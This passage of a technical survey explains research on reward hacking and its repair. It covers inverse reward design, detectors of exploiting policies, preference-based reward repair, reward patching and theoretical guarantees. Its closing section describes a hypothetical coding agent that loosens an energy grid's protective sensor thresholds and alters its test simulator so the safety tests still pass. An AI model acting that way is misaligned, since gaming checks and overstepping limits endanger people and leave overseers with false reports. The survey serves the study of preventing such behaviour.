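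A harder version removed the lava feature, leaving the robot with 50 raw measurements per square. IRD still worked well when the designer's reward used those measurements directly. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the reward used the labels. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. IRD reasoned from behaviour that depended on the labels. Because the labels are a non-linear function of the measurements, it was harder to find a linear reward on the measurements that matched that behaviour.

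A robot that avoids whatever is unfamiliar would also avoid good things, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. Their method needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it assumes that designers make random errors rather than systematic ones. Also, although the robot avoids lava, the designer doesn't learn before deployment that the reward left lava out.

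### Asking the designer about new environments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the next step to be asking the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same model of how a designer picks a proxy from a set of options. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them into one estimate of the true reward, so the designer doesn't have to find a single formula that works everywhere.

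He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, generate the environments to ask about. Designers already revise their rewards whenever a robot misbehaves somewhere new, and in practice this can continue after release. He and Dragan's method tries to bring the revisions forward:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in a few environments.
2. The program uses the IRD model to estimate which true rewards are plausible.
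3. It searches a large set of development environments for the one where the designer's answer would be most informative.
4. The designer revises the reward to work there, and the program updates its estimate.

The acquisition function is the expected drop in uncertainty about the true weights w:

I(w; M) = H(w | answers so far) − E[H(w | answers so far and the answer for M)]

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 0 when the outcome is certain. If two plausible rewards would make a car drive identically in some environment, asking the designer about that environment provides no information. If they would make it drive differently, a designer who always answers correctly provides 1 bit, and one who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits.

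He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among obstacles and other cars. The reward was a weighted sum of six features. With both simulated designers and robotics experts, the method found harder test cases and sped up the design process. The current reward failed in many of the environments the method proposed. Unlike other programs that search for edge cases, the method doesn't need a hard rule defining failure.

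The questions can only be as varied as the development environments. He and Dragan acknowledge that a robot may fail in unanticipated ways if deployment differs drastically from all of them. The acquisition function also misses any mistake that all the plausible rewards share. ReQueST's uncertainty queries have the same limitation, but its high-reward queries could still find such a mistake. The designer can add a missing feature to He and Dragan's reward, but only after noticing that it is missing.

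### Detecting policies that exploit a reward

Inspecting the policy a reward produced can also show that the reward needs repair. Pan and colleagues set this up as a detection task in 2022, after finding that more capable agents often did worse on the true reward. Section 1's traffic example measured capability by network size, but other kinds of capability also mattered. In a version of the Atari game Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In traffic, giving the cars finer control over their acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and reduced the true reward.

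The changes in behaviour could be subtle. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy reward covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals showed any strain. This policy kept both infections and average restrictions low, and its only flaw was that the public might not have accepted it.

For the detection task, called Polynomaly, Pan and colleagues gave each detector a trusted policy that people had checked. The detector ran an unknown policy in the simulator and, at regular intervals, compared its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same state. A large distance suggested reward hacking. The table shows each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives 50%.

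| Proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, area too small | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

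Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The two detectors that used average distance did little better than guessing on the speed proxy, even though this was the proxy under which cars parked on the ramp.

The scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones make only 21 pairs, so a detector that scored 81.0% ordered 17 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also report F-1 scores, which combine the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that are flagged. All three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task, but flagging every policy would give the same score.

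One of the researchers labelled the policies using their true rewards and left out ambiguous ones, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. Measuring a policy's distance from a trusted one also can't distinguish a hack from an improvement. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the detector would have to withstand the agent optimising against it.

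### Learning a correction from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, went on to repair rewards in three of the same simulators. In their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), a neural network g learns what to add to the written reward for each transition from state s to s′ by action a:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

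The correction g starts at zero. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A judge compares trajectories from the two, and PBRR refits g to all the comparisons so far.

A comparison shows that the reward is wrong but not which part to change. Section 1's cleaning robot earned 20 points for repeatedly dumping dirt and 8 for honest work. When a person prefers the honest trajectory, the correction could take more than 12 points from the first or add more than 12 to the second. PBRR's training loss favours taking points away:

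L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · mean[g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean[g(τ_preferred)²]

The first term is the ordinary loss for fitting preferences. The second discourages changes to the rewards of pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. For pairs it ranked wrongly, the third discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, which favors correcting the ranking by lowering the other trajectory's reward.

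PBRR's loss made a large difference in a small gridworld where an agent should water every tomato. A sprinkler square makes all the tomatoes look watered, so the written reward is high when the agent stands there. The reference policy waters only three tomatoes. With the ordinary loss alone, g raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent also learned to water only three. PBRR's loss preserved the incentive to water the others.

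The number of comparisons varied widely:

| Task | Trajectories from each policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato gridworld | 19 | 361 |
| Traffic | 19 | 361 |
| Blood glucose | 39 | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | 79 | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR substantially outperformed every alternative in all tasks except traffic, where it matched a method that learned the whole reward from preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first used three seeds and then added six. Across all nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round for three of the four tasks. After PBRR received its first comparisons, no alternative was ever significantly better than it.

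The method that learned a reward model from scratch produced a new reward hack in the gridworld. After 1,800 comparisons, the model had learned that entering a tomato square is good but not that only the first visit waters the tomato, so the agent stayed on one tomato.

A program that knew the true reward made all the comparisons. A person would need almost 13 hours to compare the 6,241 pairs in one pandemic round at 7.4 seconds each, the time a plain comparison took in the DROPJ driving experiment. Judging a trajectory of 192 lockdown decisions is surely slower than judging a clip of a car. Sorting the trajectories into ranked groups might take less work, since the pairs come from only 158 of them. Labelling errors would still matter. In the gridworld, performance fell when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise in the labels, which lowers the chance of judging a pair correctly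 from, for example, 90% to 75%.

### Where a repair stops

PBRR can stop too early. Take four ways of cleaning an office, again with invented numbers:

| Behaviour | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dumping dirt and collecting it again | 20 | 0 |
| Cleaning half the office | 10 | 5 |
| Cleaning the whole office | 9 | 8 |
| The reference policy | 4 | 3 |

In the first round the judge prefers the reference policy to dumping, so PBRR lowers the reward for dumping below 4. The robot now cleans half the office. The judge prefers that to the reference policy, and the written reward also scores it higher, so PBRR makes no further changes and the robot never cleans the whole office. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure. In the version they tested, a repair removes behaviour worse than the reference policy but may leave mediocre behaviour.

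A repaired reward can also fail under further training. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the finished rewards, extra training maintained or improved results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance in the glucose task eventually deteriorated. They recommend training the final policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. A developer who later uses a longer run or a stronger algorithm therefore can't rely on the earlier result.

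The procedure also relied partly on the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. The researchers chose network sizes and learning rates using comparisons that included trajectories from a policy trained on that reward.

In the glucose task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the cost of treatment as the proxy and the patient's health as the true aim. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and cost as the true aim of a patient who struggles to pay, so a reward successfully repaired in one paper would be misspecified in the other.

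### Patching a learned reward

Retraining a reward can disturb parts of it that were right. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) leaves the learned model unchanged and lowers its reward only for particular states. The model is a set of small networks trained to compress and reconstruct the states in demonstrations. States the networks reconstruct well get a reward near 1, and states they reconstruct badly get a reward near 0. But the networks may also reconstruct undemonstrated states well, so a walking robot might get a high reward for holding an odd pose and learn to stand still.

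The correction is a loop, which they call a flywheel:

1. A search program samples states and keeps those with a high reward. It samples more densely around flaws it has found and less in areas it has already covered.
2. A verifier checks whether each state really breaks a rule.
3. For each confirmed flaw, the program proposes a patch, which lowers the reward around that state.
4. It tests the patch against the demonstrated states. If any of them would lose reward, it narrows the patch, and if the narrowest version still fails, it rejects the patch.

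The patched reward of a state s is

r_P(s) = clip(r₀(s) − λ S(s), 0, r_max)

where r₀ is the original reward, λ is the enforcement weight and the clip keeps the result between 0 and r_max. S adds up the effects of the patches:

S(s) = min(1, Σₑ αₑ(s) Σⱼ ηⱼ exp(−‖zₑ(s) − cⱼ‖² / 2σⱼ²))

Network e compresses the state to a short list of numbers zₑ(s), and αₑ(s) is that network's share of the overall reconstruction. The inner sum covers the patches assigned to network e, each with a centre cⱼ, a width σⱼ and a strength ηⱼ.

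Suppose a single network gives a state a reward of 0.9, and a patch of strength 0.8 is centred on that state, with λ = 1. The patch lowers the reward to 0.1. Other states that started at 0.9 drop to 0.41 if they are one width from the centre and to 0.79 if they are two widths away. Beyond 3.72 widths, the program rounds the patch's effect to zero.

The test in step 4 doesn't allow any demonstrated state to lose reward. The narrowest patch in the strictest setting has a width of 0.15, so the program can't place one within about 0.56 of a protected state. Bad behaviour therefore keeps its reward if the compressing network maps it very close to a demonstration.

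### The same patches, switched on and off

Malomgré and Simoens tested whether patches change behaviour by simulating eight four-legged robots walking in both directions through narrow corridors. They wrote four rules that the demonstrations didn't contain: stay 0.13 units from walls, stay near the demonstrated route, keep to the right and keep a distance from other robots. The demonstrators walked on the right 50.6% of the time, so the robots could not have learned to keep right from them.

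The control condition used the same patches but set λ, the enforcement weight, to 0, so the patches had no effect on the reward. Only this weight differed between conditions, so a difference in results beyond random variation has to come from enforcement. This is a cleaner comparison than most in this field. Osei's corrected cleaning robot, for instance, had also trained for longer than the uncorrected one.

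With enforcement on, collisions fell from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot, averaged over eight seeds. In separate runs for the lane rule, time spent on the right rose from 50% to 98%.

Malomgré and Simoens also measured the reward itself, which a developer could do before training any policy. Among the states that still earned a reward, the share too close to a wall fell from 18.9% to 6.0%. But the robots' distance from walls improved little, because eight of them in a narrow corridor push one another against the sides. Checking the reward alone would have overstated the improvement in behaviour.

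Moderate enforcement of the distance rule raised the task success rate from 0.82 to 0.90, perhaps because robots that collide less learn more easily. The lane rule reduced task success. At a weight that produced 96% compliance, no seed reached a 50% success rate.

The collision result took some tuning. At the first separation distance tried, 0.35, the distance rule did almost nothing, because a robot covers about that much ground between decisions. The patches worked at 0.50, but someone had to watch the collisions to discover the problem.

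Fixing the seeds did not make the results reproducible. Malomgré and Simoens ran the experiments twice with identical code and seeds on a mixed set of computers, and 443 of 832 results differed. One run gave 1.60 collisions on one type of processor and 2.00 on another. The averages over eight seeds changed by only about 4%, far too little to explain a drop from 1.90 to 0.27.

### Patches or a check at every step

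If a program can check a rule, a developer could apply the rule throughout training instead of converting it into patches. Malomgré and Simoens call this run-time enforcement and compare it with using patches. It lowers the reward for breaking a rule but doesn't block the action, so it isn't a filter of the kind described in Section 1.

In the corridors, patches let the robots get more done for the same number of collisions. The table gives task throughput.

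| Method | At 0.90 collisions per robot | At 0.60 collisions per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 3.83 | 3.62 |
| Run-time, strict rule | 3.03 | 2.87 |
| Run-time, graded rule | 3.63 | 3.29 |

The strict run-time rule had the lowest collision rate, 0.21 per robot, but its throughput was 1.87, compared with 2.27 for the patches, which had 0.27 collisions per robot. The graded rule, whose penalty grows with the violation, came fairly close to the patches. Part of the patches' advantage may therefore come from making milder corrections rather than from placing them precisely.

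The second comparison used Ant, a standard simulated four-legged robot, which earned 10 points for each checkpoint it passed. Three rules limited its speed, its tilt and the speed of its hips. About 78% of the states in the training data broke at least one rule, so here the rules conflicted with the demonstrations and the task.

| Method | Return | States breaking any limit | States breaking the hip limit |
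|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 2.89 | 88.4% | 56.3% |
| Patches for all three limits | 5.22 | 80.2% | 45.4% |
| Tight patches for the hip limit | 3.30 | 70.4% | 41.4% |
| Run-time, hard | 0.20 | 1.9% | 12.9% |
| Run-time, smooth | 1.72 | 1.6% | 13.5% |

Patches for all three limits raised the return but left four in five states in violation. Hard run-time enforcement nearly eliminated violations, but the robot barely moved. If checkpoints were the only source of return, that robot passed about one checkpoint every 50 episodes. Even the best patched robot passed only about one every two episodes, so none of these agents was good at the task.

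The run-time figures are also inconsistent. The hip limit is broken in 12.9% of states, but at least one limit is broken in only 1.9%, which is impossible because the second figure should include every state counted in the first. Unless the two columns come from different measurements, one of them is wrong. Both figures are far lower than the violation rate with patches.

The patches did so little partly because they can only take away the learned reward. The robot still gets 10 points for reaching a checkpoint, no matter how it gets there. In related Ant experiments, patches reduced violations when the robot trained on the learned reward alone, but reduced them less once the task reward was added. The search for flaws also covers only the learned reward. Similarly, the queries in Rahtz and colleagues' apple-eating experiments left out a bonus that the agent was also pursuing.

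Hard run-time enforcement doesn't change the checkpoint reward either, but it removes the learned reward from every state outside the permitted range, including states that no search would have found. A robot can still keep collecting the learned reward by standing still in an approved pose, which is probably why it stopped moving.

These Ant results are preliminary. Most runs stopped at less than half their planned length, each method had five seeds, and Malomgré and Simoens give no measure of the spread. The robots also started some episodes near demonstrated states to make learning easier. The experiment had no version with the patches present but switched off, so it isolates their effect less well than the corridor comparison does.

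In a larger test on five standard simulated robots, the verifier flagged any state outside the range of the demonstrations. Patched rewards gave a higher average return than unpatched ones on four of the five robots. The biggest gain was on Ant, from 3,974 to 4,816, but the unpatched results had a standard deviation of 1,099 across five seeds. Malomgré and Simoens also reported the best of several patch settings for each robot. A state outside the range isn't necessarily bad, so a higher return doesn't show that the patches removed any reward hacking.

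The main argument for patches is that they store judgements that are too slow or costly to repeat at every step, such as a person's opinion or the result of a long simulation. Looking up stored patches is fast. With a million stored, the program could evaluate 1,000 states in about 15 milliseconds. But every verifier in these experiments was a rule quick enough to run at every step. For such rules, Malomgré and Simoens concede that a direct check may be simpler, especially when reducing violations is the priority. They tested patches on only one kind of reward model, and neither the patches nor the run-time penalties guarantee that an agent will obey a rule.

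## What theory says a learned model can guarantee

An experiment shows that a correction worked in the environments tested, while a theorem also covers untested environments where its premises hold. Most theorems about learned rewards and constraints are short and easy to follow, but their premises are hard to check in a real system.

### When a proxy ranks policies correctly

Skalse and colleagues define two rewards as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

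J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the values of a policy under the two rewards. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy that scores higher on the proxy is never worse on the true reward. This holds trivially if one of the rewards gives every policy the same value. It also holds if the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically.

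Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only unhackable cases when the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random. Section 1's house with three equally important rooms shows why randomness matters. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but hackable if it can clean a room with some probability. For example, one policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, and another cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always. The first policy has the higher proxy value (0.6 versus 0.5) but the lower true value (0.6 versus 1.5).

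The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of rewards, in which the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action there. If the designer can adjust a policy's probabilities slightly in every direction, some adjustment will raise the policy's value under one reward function and lower it under the other, unless exactly the same adjustments raise both. The theorem therefore applies to any set that contains a policy and all small changes to it. It still holds if the designer considers only policies that are close to optimal, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets meet this condition.

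If the policies are limited to a finite list, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. In that case, every reward ranks the policies in one order along the line, in the reverse order, or all equal. The corrected theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, not that the designer's proxy is one.

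Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they disagree only about behaviour that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a low proxy reward and a high true one, but training wouldn't produce such a robot. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking, and Pan and colleagues' experiments support this. Skalse and colleagues advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

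### What a constraint changes

A constraint shrinks the set of allowed policies, and how much this helps depends on the kind of constraint. A budget on average cost usually leaves room for small changes to a policy, so the theorem still applies to the policies within budget. The budget can limit how much harm a hack does, as Osei's bound for the cleaning gridworld shows, but it doesn't make the proxy unhackable.

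Banning particular actions outright can make a proxy reward unhackable. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ only on dumping dirt. A policy that never dumps has the same value under both, so the two rewards are equivalent once dumping is banned. This is the best result a constraint model can achieve, and it requires the ban to cover every action that makes the two rewards rank policies differently. If the model fails to ban dumping behind the sofa, policies that dump there are still allowed and the proxy is still hackable.

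### A bound that needs accuracy everywhere

A weaker guarantee allows some error in the reward but limits the resulting error in a policy's predicted return. If the learned reward r̂ is within ε of the true reward r for every state and action, and γ is the discount factor, then the predicted return over a whole trajectory is wrong by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ).

Let π̂ be the best policy under r̂ and π* the best under r, and write Ĵ and J for their values under the two rewards. The loss from choosing π̂ is

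J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The outer brackets are each at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle one is at most zero because π̂ is the best policy under r̂. The total loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound is 2, compared with a maximum return of 100.

The same reasoning applies to a constraint model. If the predicted cost is never more than ε below the true cost, a policy whose predicted total is at most d has a true total of at most d + ε/(1 − γ). To keep the true total within d, a designer can lower the limit on the predicted total by ε/(1 − γ), which is 1 in the example above. If d is 0.5, the new limit is −0.5, which no policy can meet when costs can't be negative. ε would have to be at least halved before this method could guarantee anything.

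These bounds depend on the largest error, but a test set measures the average error. Suppose the reward model is right in 999 of 1,000 states and gives a reward of 1 in the last, where the true reward is 0. Its average error is 0.001, which the formula would turn into a loss of at most 0.2. But if the best behaviour earns a true reward of 0.9 per step, the agent goes to the overrated state and stays there, losing about 90.

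Searching for the highest predicted reward favours options that the model overrates, even when its errors are small and average to zero. If 100 options are all truly worth 0, and the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction will be about 0.25 on average. With 10,000 options, it will be about 0.39. A more capable agent can consider more options, so it needs a more accurate reward model to get the same guarantee.

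Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a uniform limit on error rarely holds in real cases of reward hacking, because a proxy can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states. These are often states the designer did not anticipate.

### What random queries miss

Generated queries are a way of finding such states before deployment. If a generator produces a particular hazard once in 1,000 draws, the probability that 1,000 independent draws all miss it is

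(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Reducing this to 0.01 takes 4,603 draws. At about eight seconds per query, roughly the labelling speed in the DROPJ driving experiment, labelling them would take ten hours. For a hazard that appears once in a million draws, it would take about 10,000 hours.

Real environments usually contain more than one hazard. If there are 20, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any draw, 1,000 draws will miss about seven on average, and the chance of seeing all 20 is about 1 in 10,000. Labellers also have to recognise a hazard when a query shows it. If they label it correctly only 80% of the time, the probability of getting no correct label for a given hazard rises from 0.37 to 0.45.

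With optimised queries, the computer does most of the searching. Suppose it generates 1,000 trajectories, shows the person only the one with the highest predicted reward, and does this ten times. If the reward model overrates the hazard more than anything else, the person sees it as soon as it appears among the candidates. For a hazard that appears in one trajectory in 1,000, the probability of missing it is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, after the person has labelled only ten clips. ReQueST's optimiser can do better still, because it doesn't depend on the hazard turning up in a random sample.

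The improvement depends on the reward model giving the hazard a high score. If the model gives it a neutral score, the hazard will never be the top candidate by itself, and a search for high reward may be less likely to find it than random draws. It might still appear in a query if it lies on the way to something the model scores highly, which is a reason to start queries from the states where the agent will start work.

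No acquisition function can find a hazard that the world model is unable to generate, because sampling and optimisation can only select from trajectories that the model can generate. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a porcelain cup. If the recordings contain nothing that breaks, the imagined robot can drop the cup without breaking it, and the labeller will approve.

### Errors in the world model

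A world model can also be wrong about what it does represent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition of hackability to this case. A world model is exploitable if, under the same reward, it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. Over all stochastic policies, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or one of the two rankings is trivial. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies guarantees that hackability can be avoided for rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that exploitability can be avoided for world models.

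The paper also gives a more forgiving result, which ignores small disagreements. Let δ be the largest error in the world model's predictions for any state and action, measured as total variation distance (the most by which two distributions can differ on the probability of any event). Let η be the tolerance, so that a disagreement counts only if each ranking favours its own choice by more than η. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such disagreement exists as long as the effective planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

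H = ½ [(1 + η) + √((1 − η)² + 4η/δ)]

At η = 1 this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A world model whose predictions are never off by more than 0.01 is safe for a horizon of 11 steps. For 101 steps, the error has to be below 0.0001.

δ is again a maximum, so a single region that the recordings never covered may bring it close to 1, which shrinks the guaranteed horizon to about two steps. ReQueST uses the same world model for its planner and its queries, so an error in that model can both hide a hazard from the labeller and lead the agent into it. According to the paper, small, rare errors in ranking are unlikely to matter for safety in practice. Its proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

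### When demonstrations fix a constraint

The guarantees for constraint inference depend on what the designer already knows. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume a known task cost and known dynamics. As with CF-KKT, any trajectory with a lower cost than a good demonstrator's must then pass through an unsafe state. At least one of the states on that trajectory that appear in no safe demonstration must be unsafe, so if there is only one such state, it is certainly unsafe. Their method learns a guaranteed subset of the unsafe states, so in the ideal case it never flags a safe state but may miss unsafe ones.

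*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* offers the opposite guarantee. It describes each policy by its average features and assumes that costs are weighted sums of those features. Suppose three delivery carts are safe. The first averages 4 minutes near people and none near a furnace, the second averages 6 minutes near the furnace and none near people, and the third goes near neither. A cart that mixes these behaviours has a cost equal to a weighted average of theirs, so it also stays within the limit. An average of one minute near each is therefore guaranteed safe, but three minutes near each is not, because no mixture of the three carts produces it. The set of all mixtures is the largest set that demonstrations can guarantee is safe without more assumptions.

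Demonstrations leave a region of states and behaviour that is neither certainly safe nor certainly unsafe. A designer must either give up performance by forbidding this region or accept missed hazards by allowing it. More demonstrations of the same task may not shrink it. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the set of all cost functions that fit an expert's behaviour, and bounds the error in estimating that set by the errors in the estimated dynamics and expert policy. Perfect estimates of both would remove the error, but the set could still contain many different cost functions.

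Demonstrations of several tasks reveal more about a safety constraint than demonstrations of one, because a constraint changes the expert's behavior only where it conflicts with the task's reward. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) learns one constraint from several tasks and proves guarantees on the resulting policy's performance and safety, even when the expert is suboptimal.

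### Transfer to new rewards and new dynamics

A state that is truly forbidden stays forbidden when the reward changes. A new reward can therefore expose forbidden states that a learned constraint missed, but the constraint's correct labels still hold.

New dynamics are a bigger problem. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, including many where nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, if the demonstrators' cart is driving towards a staircase at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop, the learned constraint forbids being any closer than that at that speed. This is stricter than necessary for a cart with better brakes. A heavy cart that needs 4 metres can no longer stop in time when it is 3 metres away, but a filter that checks only the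 current state would let it continue. A planner that uses the heavy cart's true dynamics would avoid the fall, because it can predict that the cart will end up in a forbidden state. The same constraint model may therefore transfer safely as a limit on plans but not as a filter.

Folding the constraint into the reward, as Hugessen and colleagues do, makes transfer harder to guarantee. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if the reward can be any function of state and action, a reward learned under constraints doesn't reliably carry over to new limits and even slightly different dynamics. Restricting the reward's form can solve this, but the designer has to know a suitable form.

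Another solution is to observe experts in more than one environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a learned reward transfers to any dynamics. The conditions require at least two experts acting under sufficiently different dynamics. With one expert, they guarantee transfer only to small changes in the dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues choose the environments in which to request demonstrations, and prove an upper bound on the number needed for transfer to any dynamics. The bound doesn't grow with the number of environments available. These results concern rewards, and each assumes that the experts all have the same one.

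### Staying near a trusted policy

Another kind of guarantee doesn't require the reward to be accurate everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the designer has a base policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy but getting less true reward than the base policy.

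Let μ be the share of its time, with later steps counting for less, that a policy spends on each action in each state. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from the base policy π₀. It is the average of μ_π/μ_π₀ − 1 over what π does. If π never does anything that π₀ never does, then

[J(π) − J(π₀)]/σ ≥ (1/ρ) × ( [J̃(π) − J̃(π₀)]/σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) )

Here J is the true value and J̃ the proxy value, both averaged per step, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. At ρ = 0.9, a proxy gain of one standard deviation with χ² = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63 standard deviations. With χ² = 9, the bound falls to −0.34, which does not rule out a loss.

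The divergence grows quickly when a policy often does something the base policy rarely does. If the base policy dumps dirt 0.1% of the time and the new policy dumps it half the time, χ² is about 249. The proxy would have to improve by 6.9 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any true improvement, which discourages the hack even if no one has identified it.

Developers of chat assistants already keep a trained model near its starting point, usually by penalising changes in the probabilities of its responses. Laidlaw and colleagues show that limiting changes to action probabilities can't give a similar guarantee for tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two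 kinds of limit are equivalent.

They tested both in simulation. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, usual penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
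| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks. In the pandemic task, however, staying close to the base policy lost most of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the penalty weight that gave each method the highest true reward, which a developer couldn't do.

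The guarantee has limits. The designer has to estimate ρ by judging a sample of the base policy's behaviour. The divergence is also too complex to calculate exactly, so the method estimates it with a classifier trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and the theorem doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes. The bound also covers only average reward, so a policy can satisfy it while causing a rare disaster that the base policy would have avoided. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops another training method from the same definition.

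### Fixed rewards and growing capability

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that a reward fixed in advance tends to lead to catastrophe once an agent is capable enough. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer could patch any single failure after noticing it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

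Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and the proxy contains no information about that environment beyond what the true reward contains.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other and of which outcomes are attainable.

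An agent that knows nothing and acts at random is mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. A capable agent that pursues an unrelated goal is much worse. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins. One lands heads with probability V†, and the other with a probability slightly above the average true reward from pursuing the best unrelated goal. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and has to describe enough safe ones to cover every case.

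How alarming this is depends on the numbers. With V† = 0.5 and 0.01 for the other coin, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two clips provides at most one bit, so this would take millions of comparisons, which a large company could afford. If p is one in a trillion, it would take trillions. Marklund and colleagues suggest, with illustrative figures rather than measurements, that describing a single safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that millions or billions of such descriptions might be needed.

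The independence assumption is also open to doubt. If it held exactly, a safety classifier could learn nothing about one outcome from another, so training it would be pointless. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the factor 1/p may stay just as large. They still assume that the groups are independent of each other, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

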